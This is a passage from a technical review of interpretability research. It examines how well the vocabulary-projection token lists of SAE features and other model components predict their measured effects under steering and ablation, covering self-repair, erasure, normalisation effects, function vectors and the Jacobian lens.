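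Two of their examples show the difference. A feature in layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B has a list of spellings of "primary", an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. With strong amplification, the model continued "She saw a" with "school school school", as if the previous word had been "primary". The feature affects the output by promoting what follows the listed word. A feature in layer 22 has a list of spellings of "hair", an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. With moderate amplification, the model wrote about a girl whose hair was a mess, and with strong amplification it wrote only "hair".

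The few features with high input and output scores mostly behave like the "primary" feature. One in layer 18 has a list dominated by "contact" in several languages, with "lenses" further down. Amplifying it made the model write "lenses" repeatedly. Its fairly good output score of 0.22 probably comes from "lenses", so a reader who labelled the feature "contact" would misunderstand its effect. Arad and colleagues checked this pattern by measuring how often two words occur together, using only 100 to 200 word pairs per model. Features with high input scores tended to generate words that commonly accompany the top token on their list.

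### Do high output scores predict better steering?

Arad and colleagues next let the models write up to 20 tokens after each of 50 neutral openings. They measured "generation success", the average number of listed tokens per text. For each feature, they tried twelve strengths, discarded those that produced more than three listed tokens per text, and chose the remaining strength that best balanced generation success with fluency.

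Generation success averaged 0.5 to 0.6 over all features. About 60% of features had an output score below 0.01, and removing them raised the average by about 0.4. With a threshold of 0.9, the average reached 1.1 to 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random made no significant difference.

Part of the gain comes from dropping early layers, since features from the later layers alone averaged about 0.8 without the filter. The filter still helped within those layers, again reaching 1.1 to 1.4, so the output score contains information beyond the layer number.

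However, generation success counts the same 20 tokens as the output score. If amplification makes one of them very likely as the next word, it's not surprising that they also appear within the next 20 words. The result shows that the effect holds beyond one prompt and one token, but not that the text is about the concept a reader would see in the list.

AxBench, a public benchmark for steering methods, is a more independent check. It names a concept in words, and a language model rates the steered text from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it contains the concept, whether it is fluent and whether it is relevant to the user's instruction. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a 0 on any of them makes the overall score 0. Arad and colleagues tested 1,000 pairs of concepts and features from an instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the judge.

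| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as AxBench reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| Output score at least 0.01 | 0.338 | 0.454 |
| Output score at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1 (learns a direction from labelled examples) | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The nearly threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe compares their filtered scores with the scores AxBench reported. Their own unfiltered scores were much higher than AxBench's, a difference they attribute to different instructions or an unstable judge. Filtering multiplied those unfiltered scores by 1.9 in layer 20 and by 1.2 in layer 31.

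The comparison with other methods is also uneven, because the filtered averages leave out every concept whose feature failed the filter, while the other methods' averages include all the concepts. Even so, the gains suggest that a feature that promotes its listed tokens is more likely to be useful for steering.

The score also takes much longer to compute than the list. At about six seconds per feature on one GPU, scoring the 16,384 features in each of Gemma-2-2B's 26 layers would take a month.

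### Descriptions from the projection and from amplification

Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions in words instead of the tokens themselves. They compared three methods, with GPT-4o mini writing most of the descriptions:

- MaxAct uses the text that activates the feature most.
- VocabProj uses the top 50 and bottom 50 tokens of the vocabulary projection.
- TokenChange uses the 20 tokens at each end of a list made by amplification. It runs the model on 32 random snippets of text, clamps the feature to a high value, and averages each token's change in logit over all positions.

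VocabProj calculates the direct effect from the weights, while TokenChange measures the total effect. The descriptions were graded on text the model generated. It continued three short openings, such as "I think", with the feature clamped at four different values, which gave 12 texts. Clamping two random features gave two more sets of 12, and GPT-4o mini had to pick the set that matched the description. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

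The table gives the percentage of correct choices. The last column is for all three descriptions joined together.

| Components | MaxAct | VocabProj | TokenChange | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B, residual stream SAEs | 49.2 | 56.5 | 54.9 | 66.9 |
| Gemma-2-2B, MLP SAEs | 35.1 | 37.2 | 40.3 | 49.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, residual stream SAEs | 71.8 | 64.2 | 72.0 | 75.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MLP SAEs | 49.6 | 48.2 | 53.1 | 55.5 |
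| Llama-3.1-8B Instruct, neurons | 36.9 | 45.8 | 43.8 | 44.6 |
| GPT-2 Small, residual stream SAEs | 44.1 | 42.8 | 43.4 | 46.9 |
| GPT-2 Small, MLP SAEs | 34.0 | 38.3 | 36.5 | 37.2 |

Each figure has a margin of error of two to three points. VocabProj scores clearly higher than MaxAct for Gemma's residual stream features and Llama's neurons, but clearly lower for Llama's residual stream features. Most of the other differences are within the margin of error. These results are more mixed than Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest when they write that the two output-based methods beat MaxAct on this test for all models and feature types.

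The accuracies are also low in absolute terms. A judge would get 56.5% by knowing the answer for 35% of the features and guessing on the rest. For Gemma's MLP features, the equivalent share is 6%. A wrong choice doesn't always mean the token list is wrong, since the description may be poor, the judge may miss the theme, or 25 tokens of text may be too few to show it. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that MLP features are harder to steer because each MLP layer changes the residual stream only gradually. VocabProj also did worse in early layers and gradually improved in later ones, consistent with the output scores of Arad and colleagues.

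A description of what the feature suppresses could pass this test as a description of what it promotes, because two of the four clamping values are negative and the describing model sees both ends of the token list. The negative values are also outside the feature's normal range, since SAE features never take negative values in normal use.

Three graduate students made the same three-way choice for 100 features, and the language model outperformed them on a standard test of whether a model can replace human annotators, which supports using it as the judge. In a separate exercise, six graduate students rated the descriptions directly. They preferred MaxAct for describing what activates a feature and VocabProj for describing its effect, although VocabProj's lead was smaller than expected.

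If the projection perfectly predicted the effect of amplification, VocabProj and TokenChange would produce the same list. Gur-Arieh and colleagues left TokenChange out of their manual analysis because its descriptions were often similar to VocabProj's. For one feature, both methods gave weeks and weekends. But they don't report how many tokens the two lists share, which would be a more direct test than comparing descriptions. In Llama's residual stream, TokenChange was 8 points more accurate than VocabProj, so measuring the total effect sometimes adds information.

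They also compared the MaxAct and VocabProj descriptions of 100 Gemma features by hand.

| Relation | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Similar | 41% | Both describe genres such as horror and drama |
| Composition (two aspects that combine) | 23% | Political events; units of time |
| Abstraction (the projection is broader) | 23% | Bird species and wildlife; birdwatching |
| Different | 13% | Notable places and organisations; self-reflection |

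A blog post about the research, *Enhancing Automated Interpretability Pipelines with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, explains that the feature in the composition example fires on words such as "Inauguration" and "Election" and has "week", "day" and "year" on its token list. Together these suggest that the feature helps the model write phrases like "election year".

These percentages come from a favourable sample. The analysis used descriptions that had passed both the input and the output test, so we can't infer from it how often an ordinary feature's descriptions agree.

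### Using token lists to activate "dead" features

Some SAE features never activate on the text that researchers run through the model. These "dead" features made up as much as 29% of the features in some Gemma-2 SAEs. MaxAct can't describe them, but the vocabulary projection still produces a list of tokens.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues looked for text that would activate 1,850 dead features. For each feature, they made 150 sentences from its descriptions and 1,450 token sequences from its VocabProj and TokenChange lists. At least one prompt activated the feature for 62% of residual-stream features and 9% of MLP features. Most of the successful prompts were a start-of-text marker followed by a single token, and the sentences activated only 70 features.

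This test measures when a feature fires, so it doesn't show that the feature promotes its listed tokens. It also lacks a control. With 1,600 attempts per feature, some features might have responded to random tokens just as well. Testing each feature on prompts made for another would have shown how often that happens.

### Scoring the effect of an intervention

The EleutherAI team measured whether a description becomes more plausible after someone reads the amplified text. Their intervention score is

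S = average of log p(z | amplified text) − average of log p(z | normal text)

where z is the description and p is the probability that a scoring model assigns to it. If "numbers" has a probability of 2% after normal text and 10% after amplified text, the score is log 5, or 1.61.

They took text on which the feature is active and cut it off at the first token that activates the feature, which is a more natural setting than a neutral prompt. They amplified the feature from that token onward while the model wrote up to eight more tokens. The descriptions come from the tokens whose probability rose most on ten separate prompts, much as in TokenChange, so the score doesn't depend on the vocabulary projection.

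They included two controls that many steering tests lack. In layer 32 of Gemma-2-9B, features of the trained SAE scored higher than random directions amplified to the same KL divergence. The real descriptions also scored higher than descriptions shuffled between features. Random directions had no clear effect even in late layers. This is more reassuring than the result of Danilov and colleagues' steering test, which many random directions passed.

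They then compared intervention scores with scores for activation-based descriptions, which measure how well a judge can tell from the description which tokens activate the feature. In layer 32 the two scores were slightly negatively correlated, meaning that features with poor activation-based descriptions tended to have somewhat clearer effects on the output. For example, one feature makes the model write words about reputation, but a judge using its activation-based description recognised activating text only 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

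One possible reason is that a word is much easier to describe than the contexts in which it is likely to come next. But the correlation is weak, and *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* reports little correlation in the last layer or in early layers, where almost all intervention scores were low. We shouldn't infer that well-described features generally have unclear effects.

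### Interpretability and steering in 90 autoencoders

In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) made a related comparison between whole SAEs. They trained 90 SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. To score an SAE's interpretability, they gave a judge activation-based descriptions of 100 features, had it predict which passages activate each feature, and averaged its accuracy. The SAE's steering score is the average AxBench score for the same 100 features.

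The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the SAEs' interpretability and steering scores was 0.298. This means that the more interpretable SAE was also better at steering in about 65% of pairs; 50% would mean no relation. The 2026 version of *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?* gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.16 to 0.42. The correlation was strongest for the sparsest SAEs (0.54) and close to zero or slightly negative for the two least sparse groups.

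A correlation across SAEs doesn't show whether more interpretable features within one SAE steer better. It also doesn't test token lists, since the interpretability score depends only on activations.

Wang and colleagues then proposed a way to choose features for steering, called Delta Token Confidence. It measures how much amplification changes the model's certainty:

C_k = −(1/k) · (sum of the log-probabilities of the k likeliest tokens)

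ΔC_k = C_k(amplified) − C_k(normal)

Wang and colleagues set k to 1 and amplified each feature by a factor of 10 after the prompt "From my experience,". If the most likely token has a probability of 0.2 normally and 0.8 under amplification, C_1 falls from 1.61 to 0.22, so ΔC_1 is −1.39. If the highest probability falls to 0.05 instead, ΔC_1 is +1.39. They chose the features with the largest changes in either direction. They didn't consider which token was most likely, so a feature can get a high score without promoting any token on its list.

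| Average steering score (maximum 2) | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All features | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by Delta Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report an average improvement of 52.52% over the output score. The averages in the table imply improvements of 41%, 37% and 13%, so the larger figure may come from averaging percentages over individual SAEs. They also tried several subsets of the top features for each SAE and kept the one that steered best, which tends to favour subsets that did well by chance.

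The output score may also be at a disadvantage here because the target concepts come from activation-based descriptions. A feature that fires on business competition and promotes words about war could have a high output score, but the judge would check the text for business competition. So the result is weak evidence against the output score as a test of token lists.

After selection, the correlation with interpretability disappeared. Wang and colleagues conclude that interpretability is irrelevant, or possibly harmful, for the features that steer best. The 2025 version reports a correlation of −0.069, with a confidence interval from −0.20 to 0.07, but this is between interpretability and each SAE's percentage gain from selection. If one SAE improves from 0.1 to 0.2 and another from 0.2 to 0.4, both gain 100%, although the second still steers twice as well. The 2026 version describes a comparison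 with the steering score after selection, which avoids this problem, and also reports a correlation of about zero.

In both versions, the interpretability score is an average for the whole SAE, so it doesn't measure how interpretable the selected features are. To support the conclusion, the researchers would need to score those features individually.

### Are effects at unnatural strengths informative?

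With enough amplification, almost any token list will look correct. The final normalisation rescales the residual stream to a standard size. As the activation grows, the component's output vector makes up a growing share of the stream, until the normalised stream is nearly the same as the normalised output vector. Multiplying that vector by the unembedding matrix produces the token list.

We can show this with the toy component by adding RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the mean. We ignore any later layers and suppose the rest of the stream is (−3, 4), which favours "tax".

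| Activation | ice | cold | the | tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.85 | 0.00 | −1.13 | 1.41 |
| 3 | 0.68 | 1.29 | −1.24 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 1.36 | 1.32 | −0.37 | −0.52 |
| Scores in the normalised projection | 1.37 | 1.30 | −0.34 | −0.55 |

At an activation of 3, the component raises the logits of "ice" and "cold", but the order of the logits still depends on the rest of the residual stream. At an activation of 100, the logits are almost identical to the projection.

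Later layers only increase the amplification needed for this. In most current transformers, they normalise their input too, which limits what they can add to the stream, however strong the amplification. In principle, amplifying even the "primary" feature in layer 8 strongly enough would make the model write "primary". It wrote "school" because the later layers still had a large influence at the strength that Arad and colleagues used. Earlier features have more layers to outweigh, so some of the rise in output scores with depth would occur at any fixed strength.

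Holding the KL divergence equal across features keeps the effect moderate, which makes the result less predictable in advance. But the result doesn't show how much amplification each feature needed. One feature might reach a divergence of 0.25 at its usual activation, while another needs fifty times its highest activation on real text. Both are scored the same way, although the second probably does very little in ordinary use. Researchers could fix this by reporting the activation they used as a multiple of the feature's usual maximum.

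The target divergences are not unreasonably large. When Liu and Deng removed coherent features, they found median divergences of 0.02 to 0.38, so a target of 0.25 is within that range and 0.5 is above it. But they removed features that were at their peak on suitable text, whereas Gur-Arieh and colleagues clamped features at every position, including after neutral openings where the features would normally be off. The amplified feature is then available to attention heads from every earlier token, which rarely happens on real text.

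Unnatural strengths are acceptable if the aim is to steer the model, because the user only cares about the resulting text. In three of Arad and colleagues' published successful examples, the best strengths were 1.6, 4 and 6 times the activation of the most active feature on the prompt. To learn what a component normally does, it would be better to raise it in small steps within its usual range and check whether the listed tokens rise from the start.

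Generated text is too coarse to show whether amplifying a component raises its listed tokens. Amplifying either the "primary" or the "hair" feature at a low strength produced the same sentence, about a woman in black clothes. Each feature may have slightly shifted the logits of its listed tokens without changing any word the model wrote, so the experiment would have to record those logits.

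## Why do token lists and measured effects disagree?

A token list describes a component's direct effect, while ablation and amplification usually measure its total effect. The two differ by whatever the later layers do in response:

total effect = direct effect + effect through later layers

Based on the list, ablating the toy component at activation 3 should lower the logit of "ice" by 6.0. If the later layers add back 4.5, the measured fall is only 1.5.

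Two quite different mechanisms can produce that 1.5. Suppose the rest of the model always adds 2.0 to the logit of "ice".

| Case | Component | Later layers | Rest of the model | Logit of "ice" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-repair, before ablation | 6.0 | 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| Self-repair, after ablation | 0 | 4.5 | 2.0 | 6.5 |
| Erasure, before ablation | 6.0 | −4.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 |
| Erasure, after ablation | 0 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

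In self-repair, later layers compensate for the component only after it is ablated. The list is right about the normal model, where the component supplies 6.0 of the 8.0, and the ablation understates its role. In erasure, later layers cancel most of the component's output in the normal model too, so the list overstates how much of it reaches the prediction. To tell the two cases apart, an experimenter has to record what the later layers contribute in both the normal and ablated runs, as well as the logit of "ice".

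### Self-repair

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared direct and total effects in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 prompts that ask for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they computed the direct effect on the model's top token by multiplying the layer's output by the unembedding matrix. They measured the total effect by replacing the layer's output with its output on a different prompt, a method called resample ablation.

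For most prompts and layers, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's own contribution, even though ablation can also damage later layers that depend on it. In one example, removing attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 promote the same token more strongly. MLP layers that had been lowering the token's logit also lowered it less. At middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit, close to the 75% in the toy example.

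The relation was tightest at layer 23 of 32, where the size of the direct effect explained 92% of the variance in the compensation. Early layers had large total effects but almost no direct effect. The model was trained without dropout, a method that switches off random parts of the network during training, so dropout can't explain its self-repair, as earlier researchers had suggested it might.

These experiments removed whole layers on one kind of prompt. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single attention heads on ordinary text, in models from several families. They measured

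self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed self-repair on the 2% of tokens where their direct effect was largest.

The share of the effect that later layers restored varied enormously from token to token. Sometimes they restored none of it, and sometimes they overcorrected, so that removing a head that promoted the correct token made that token more likely. Because of this variation, no fixed discount on token-list scores will predict the measured effects well. Multiplying every score by 0.3, for example, would work only if later layers always restored 70%.

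When a head is removed, a few neurons often make up for much of its lost effect. In Llama-7B, the last-layer neuron that compensated most made up for at least 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. But which neurons compensate most changes with the prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron ranked among the top ten on more than 16% of tokens. Many of these neurons had been lowering the correct token's score and lowered it less once the head was gone. This is the erasure pattern in the table, so real components mix the two mechanisms.

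With the normalisation held fixed, a component's direct effect equals the token list's scores multiplied by the activation and divided by a constant. The list and the direct effect therefore always agree, so checking one against the other provides no evidence about the model. Only the total effect can measure how much of the direct effect remains after later layers respond to it.

### Effects through normalisation

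Part of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured doesn't come from any later component. The final normalisation divides the residual stream by its scale S, which is proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so the division leaves everything else a little larger. If the scale after ablation is S′, then with no later layers involved

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

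Logits here are relative to the vocabulary average. Suppose a token has a logit of 15, the head contributed 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.30 − 0.51, or −0.21, so a 2% change in scale offsets more than half of the head's contribution. A token with a logit of 0 would fall by the full 0.51, and one below the average would fall by more. Normalisation therefore hides effects mainly on tokens whose logits are already well above average.

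The result also depends on the type of ablation. For one head in Pythia-160M, the scale shrank on 91% of the tokens tested with resample ablation, 99% with mean ablation and 100% with zero ablation. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation restores around 30% of a head's direct effect on average across many layers. They counted negative percentages as zero, so noise alone would produce a positive average. They treat the figure as a sign that the mechanism exists, not as a precise estimate.

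For some neurons, normalisation accounts for most of the effect. Researchers had noticed neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 that had unusually long output vectors but barely changed any token's logit. This was puzzling because training penalises large weights, so a long vector with no use should shrink. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explains how these "entropy neurons" work. Their output vectors lie almost entirely in directions that the unembedding matrix maps to almost zero. In GPT-2 Small, about a dozen of the 768 directions are like this.

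We can give the toy model's residual stream a third dimension in which every token vector is zero. If the stream is (2, 0, 0) and a neuron adds (0, 0, 4), the neuron's projection gives every token a score of exactly 0. But the stream's length grows from 2 to 4.47, so RMSNorm divides by a larger number, and the odds of "ice" against "tax" fall from about 16 to 3.5. "Ice" is still the most likely token, but by a much smaller margin.

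Stolfo and colleagues tested this with mean ablation, once with the normalisation scale free to change and once with it fixed. For 100 random neurons, the effect on the model's loss was about the same either way. For six entropy neurons, fixing the scale removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases nearly all of it. No layers come after these neurons, so self-repair by later layers can't explain the result. Stolfo and colleagues also found entropy neurons in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma 2B and LLaMA2 7B.

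An entropy neuron still has a token list, and the tokens alone don't show that their scores are tiny, but the neuron's weights can help identify it. In both GPT-2 Small and LLaMA2 7B, the neurons with the largest share of their output vector in the unread directions also had the effects that depended most on normalisation. Publishing that share beside each list would show readers which lists to distrust.

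Stolfo and colleagues also describe "token frequency neurons", which raise or lower each token in proportion to the logarithm of its frequency. A list of ten common tokens may be accurate for such a neuron but still mislead, because the neuron affects the entire vocabulary. It too changes the model's confidence, by pushing predictions towards or away from the overall frequencies of words.

### Erasure

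Elhage and colleagues had speculated that some components free up space in the residual stream by deleting what earlier ones wrote. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear example in GELU-4L, a model with four layers. They followed the output b of one first-layer attention head through the network using the projection ratio

PR = (a · b) / |b|²

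where a is the residual stream at a later point. The ratio is 1 if the head's output is still fully present and 0 if it is gone.

The ratio stayed near 1 through the second layer, then fell to 0.12 after the third layer's attention heads. Six of that layer's eight heads wrote in the opposite direction to the first-layer head and together removed about 91% of its output. When Janiak and colleagues removed the first-layer head's output from the input to those six heads, the ratio stayed at 0.91. The six heads were therefore responding to that output rather than opposing it by coincidence.

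Anyone who projected the output of the six erasing heads onto the vocabulary would conclude that they suppress "bottom", "State" and "Church", because the first-layer head's output, which they erase, points towards those tokens. Ablating the erasing heads would probably seem to confirm this, since the first-layer head's output would survive and raise the tokens' logits. The list would pass the causal test, but the label "suppresses these words" would miss that the heads are only cancelling what the first-layer head added.

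The first-layer head is misleading in the other direction. When the text mentions something "either on the top or on the", the model predicts "bottom", and the head's direct effect favours "bottom" over "top". Janiak and colleagues replaced the head's input with 300 unrelated texts, and this direct effect barely changed. They conclude that the head doesn't contribute to the prediction. That goes a little too far, since a constant effect in favour of "bottom" still contributes. Better evidence comes from ordinary text, where the erasing heads cancelled about 61% of the first-layer head's apparent contribution to the gap between the top two tokens.

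That was one head in a very small model, but Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, 2026) found a related pattern in much larger ones. They compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds, over about 100,000 tokens. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, the additions from neighbouring layers partly opposed each other, with cosine similarities typically between −0.15 and −0.3. Unrelated vectors in Llama's 4,096 dimensions would usually have a similarity within about 0.02 of zero. The opposition was strongest in the first two thirds of each model and didn't extend to layers further apart.

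If two neighbouring layers add vectors of equal length, a cosine of −0.2 means that the second cancels a net 20% of the first. The cancellation varies by direction. Patrawala and colleagues calculated how the next layer responds to small changes in its input. Among the fifty strongest directions in a layer's output, the next layer cancelled many almost completely and strengthened others by about half. A component's token list could therefore describe something that the next layer cancels or something that it strengthens, and the list would be the same in both cases.

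They also changed the size of a layer's contribution while the model ran. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more. Removing it often made the next layer write in the missing direction, especially in early layers, so the same layers can do both erasure and self-repair. This might help explain why steering often needs large strengths, since the next layer cancels part of the increase.

GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models don't show this pattern between neighbouring layers. Much of the early work on token lists used GPT-2, so its lists may be more reliable than those of newer models. But Patrawala and colleagues measured whole layers and didn't check what happens to the tokens on any component's list. They suggest that layers add several candidate features and the next layer removes those that don't fit the context, but they didn't test this directly.

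Features in GPT-2 Small also often change between layers. Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, matched SAE features in neighbouring layers by how closely their activations correlate. At a correlation threshold of 0.95, more than half of the features appeared or disappeared from one layer to the next, rising to 80% in later layers. Under this strict threshold, a feature that splits in two or becomes slightly more specialised counts as gone. But a feature for "panic" had a close match in each of the first several layers.

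### Content that tokens do not capture

In all the cases so far, the list describes the effect at least roughly, but later layers or normalisation distort it. Later layers can also produce nearly the whole effect themselves. A component's output might determine which task those layers perform, and the token they promote would then depend on the text.

In *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023) studied how models infer a task from examples, such as "hot: cold, tall: short". In GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, they identified the ten attention heads that most helped it do this across many tasks. To get a function vector for one task, they averaged each head's output over prompts for that task and added the averages.

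They then gave GPT-J a single word with no examples and added the function vector to the residual stream at layer 9 of 28. Average accuracy over six tasks rose from 5.5% to 57.5%. In Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters, it rose from 8.2% to 83.8%. The tests used only words that the models got right when given ten examples. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, which would be expected if it works by triggering computation in later layers.

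An antonym vector should promote "cold" after "hot" and "short" after "tall", so no fixed list could contain the tokens it promotes. Most of the function vectors still had readable lists. The list for plurals begins "cards, stocks, helmets", and the one for capitals begins "Moscow, Bangkok, Paris". Todd and colleagues therefore asked whether a vector's list contains enough information to recreate its effect.

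They optimised a new vector to match the 100 most likely tokens in the original vector's projection and their relative probabilities. They also built vectors that matched the probabilities of all 50,000 or so tokens. The table gives percentage accuracy on prompts without examples.

| Task | Original vector | Rebuilt from the top 100 tokens | Rebuilt from all tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonym | 48.2 | 4.8 | 39.6 |
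| Capitalise a word | 70.5 | 5.7 | 51.5 |
| Country to capital | 83.2 | 58.1 | 29.0 |
| English to French | 44.7 | 4.8 | 42.0 |
| Present to past tense | 19.7 | 4.4 | 6.8 |
| Singular to plural | 47.0 | 23.3 | 27.4 |

The rebuilt vectors reproduced the top 100 tokens almost perfectly, yet most failed at the task. Two vectors can therefore have nearly the same token list even though one triggers antonyms about half the time and the other hardly ever does. The rebuilt vectors for capitals and plurals did better, perhaps because promoting any capital city or plural noun already brings the model closer to the right answer.

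The English-to-French list consists of nonsense tokens, but the last column shows that the vector rebuilt from all tokens worked almost as well as the original. The vocabulary projection therefore contained the information missing from the list, but it was spread over thousands of scores, too many for anyone to read. For this task, cutting the projection down to a short list loses that information.

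The pattern was reversed for capitals, with 58.1% from 100 tokens and only 29.0% from all of them. Matching more of the projection shouldn't make a vector worse, so the rebuilding method must add its own errors. One possible source is the vector's length, which the probabilities don't determine because the projection normalises the vector first. The results for capitals also varied widely between runs. A rebuilt vector's failure is therefore good evidence that the list doesn't determine the effect, but weaker evidence about how much information the list lacks.

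*AlgoTrace* (2025) repeated the 100-token test on vectors associated with steps in a model's reasoning. The rebuilt vector almost always had a smaller effect than the original, although for at least one vector the top tokens seemed to capture the effect.

Newer models show an even sharper mismatch. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) made function vectors for 12 tasks in base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. Each vector was the average residual stream on prompts with 15 examples minus the average on prompts with none. Some vectors produced the right answer more than 90% of the time but had incoherent token lists.

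These accuracies are for the best of many strengths and layers, so they don't measure how well a vector typically works. The vectors also worked best in layers 2 to 8, where projecting the residual stream through the unembedding matrix is unreliable. An incoherent list from those layers could mean that no words match the instruction the vector carries, or that matching words exist but the projection missed them.

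### A different basis in early layers

Applying the unembedding matrix to an early component assumes that a direction has the same meaning in every layer. This assumption can fail, as it did in the early layers of Llama, which has untied embeddings. A similar mismatch may contribute to the low output scores in early layers and the high recovery rates under LlamaScope.

The tuned lens, which Belrose and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies a learned matrix and offset to the residual stream at each layer before unembedding it. These are trained to make the resulting predictions match the model's final output, so the lens can learn correlations that the model doesn't use. If text that activates a certain direction is usually followed by "snow", the lens can learn to map that direction to "snow" even if removing the direction wouldn't change the model's logit for "snow".

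*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, the 2026 Anthropic study that introduced the Jacobian lens (J-lens), reports that when a prompt required the model to work out an unspoken intermediate step, the tuned lens tended to show the final answer instead of that step. The researchers found it less useful than the plain logit lens for identifying intermediate steps.

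In some of Nadaf's cases, steering worked even though the logit lens couldn't find the right answer in the unsteered model. To check whether mistranslation by the logit lens explained this, Nadaf used a simplified tuned lens, which found the answer in only 1 of 14 such cases. But this version could only scale and shift each coordinate of the residual stream separately. It couldn't rotate one direction into another, which is usually necessary to correct for a different basis. In a follow-up on ten cases, a small neural network found the answer in five, so the information was sometimes present in a form that neither lens could decode.

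The J-lens replaces the learned translation with a measured one. For each layer ℓ it computes

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

The matrix J_ℓ holds the average effect that a small change at layer ℓ has on the final residual stream, at the same position or a later one. Ignoring normalisation, the corrected scores for a component with output vector v are W_U · J_ℓ · v instead of W_U · v. The logit lens is the special case where J_ℓ is the identity matrix.

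The erasure case from the beginning of this section shows how the correction works. Suppose that later layers cancel three quarters of anything written along the first dimension and leave the second unchanged. Then J_ℓ maps the output vector (2, 0.5) to (0.5, 0.5).

| Token | Score from W_U alone | Score with the Jacobian |
|---|---|---|
| ice | 2.0 | 0.5 |
| cold | 1.9 | 0.7 |
| the | −0.5 | −0.5 |
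| tax | −0.8 | 0.1 |

At activation 3, the corrected prediction for "ice" is a fall of 1.5, which matches the measurement. "Cold" now ranks above "ice", and the component no longer seems to suppress "tax". Gur-Arieh and colleagues' TokenChange method also measures effects after the later layers have responded, but it needs separate model runs for every feature. The J-lens needs one matrix per layer, which works for every component that writes to that layer's residual stream.

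The correction can't solve every problem described here. A derivative describes small changes, so it can miss self-repair that starts only when a component is removed entirely. In that case, the correction would still predict a fall of 6.0 where ablation gives 1.5. The correction also stops before the final normalisation, so the lists for entropy neurons in the last layer remain uninformative. A vector that promotes "cold" on one prompt and "short" on another may have almost no average effect on either token. In *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026) analyse the bias from using one linear approximation everywhere and propose a modified lens that they report is better at finding the correct intermediate concepts.

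The best causal evidence for the J-lens comes from experiments that swap one concept for another. The Anthropic researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and then name it. Before it answered, they swapped the J-lens direction of the chosen item with that of another item, for example "Soccer" with "Rugby". The new item was then among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials.

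They also took ordinary vectors for the concepts, measured from the model's activations, and split each into a part that a combination of 16 J-lens directions could reproduce and a remainder. The J-lens part made up only 6 to 7% of the vector's variance, but swapping it succeeded in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder at the same strength. So J-lens directions affect the words they stand for. Some of this success is expected, because the method defines the directions by their average effect on the output. The comparison also doesn't show how well directions from the plain logit lens would have worked.

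The improvement doesn't extend to the earliest layers. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, J-lens readings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 are most informative between about 38% and 92% of the model's depth. Earlier readings are noisy, and later ones mostly show the next token. *U-Space* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, therefore takes its readings at two thirds of the model's depth. It also describes a variant, the R-Lens, which gives cleaner readings of earlier layers by limiting the errors that build up when computing derivatives through many layers.

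The LessWrong post *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the J-lens's advantage over the logit lens in small models. The J-lens ranked target tokens lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 Small and at 22 of 23 in GPT-2 Medium. At the remaining layer, the ranks were nearly equal, at 220 for the J-lens and 221 for the logit lens. GPT-2 may be a poor place to look for an advantage because its neighbouring layers lack the systematic opposition that Patrawala and colleagues found elsewhere, which leaves the J-lens less to correct. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that the J-lens improves token lists in every model.

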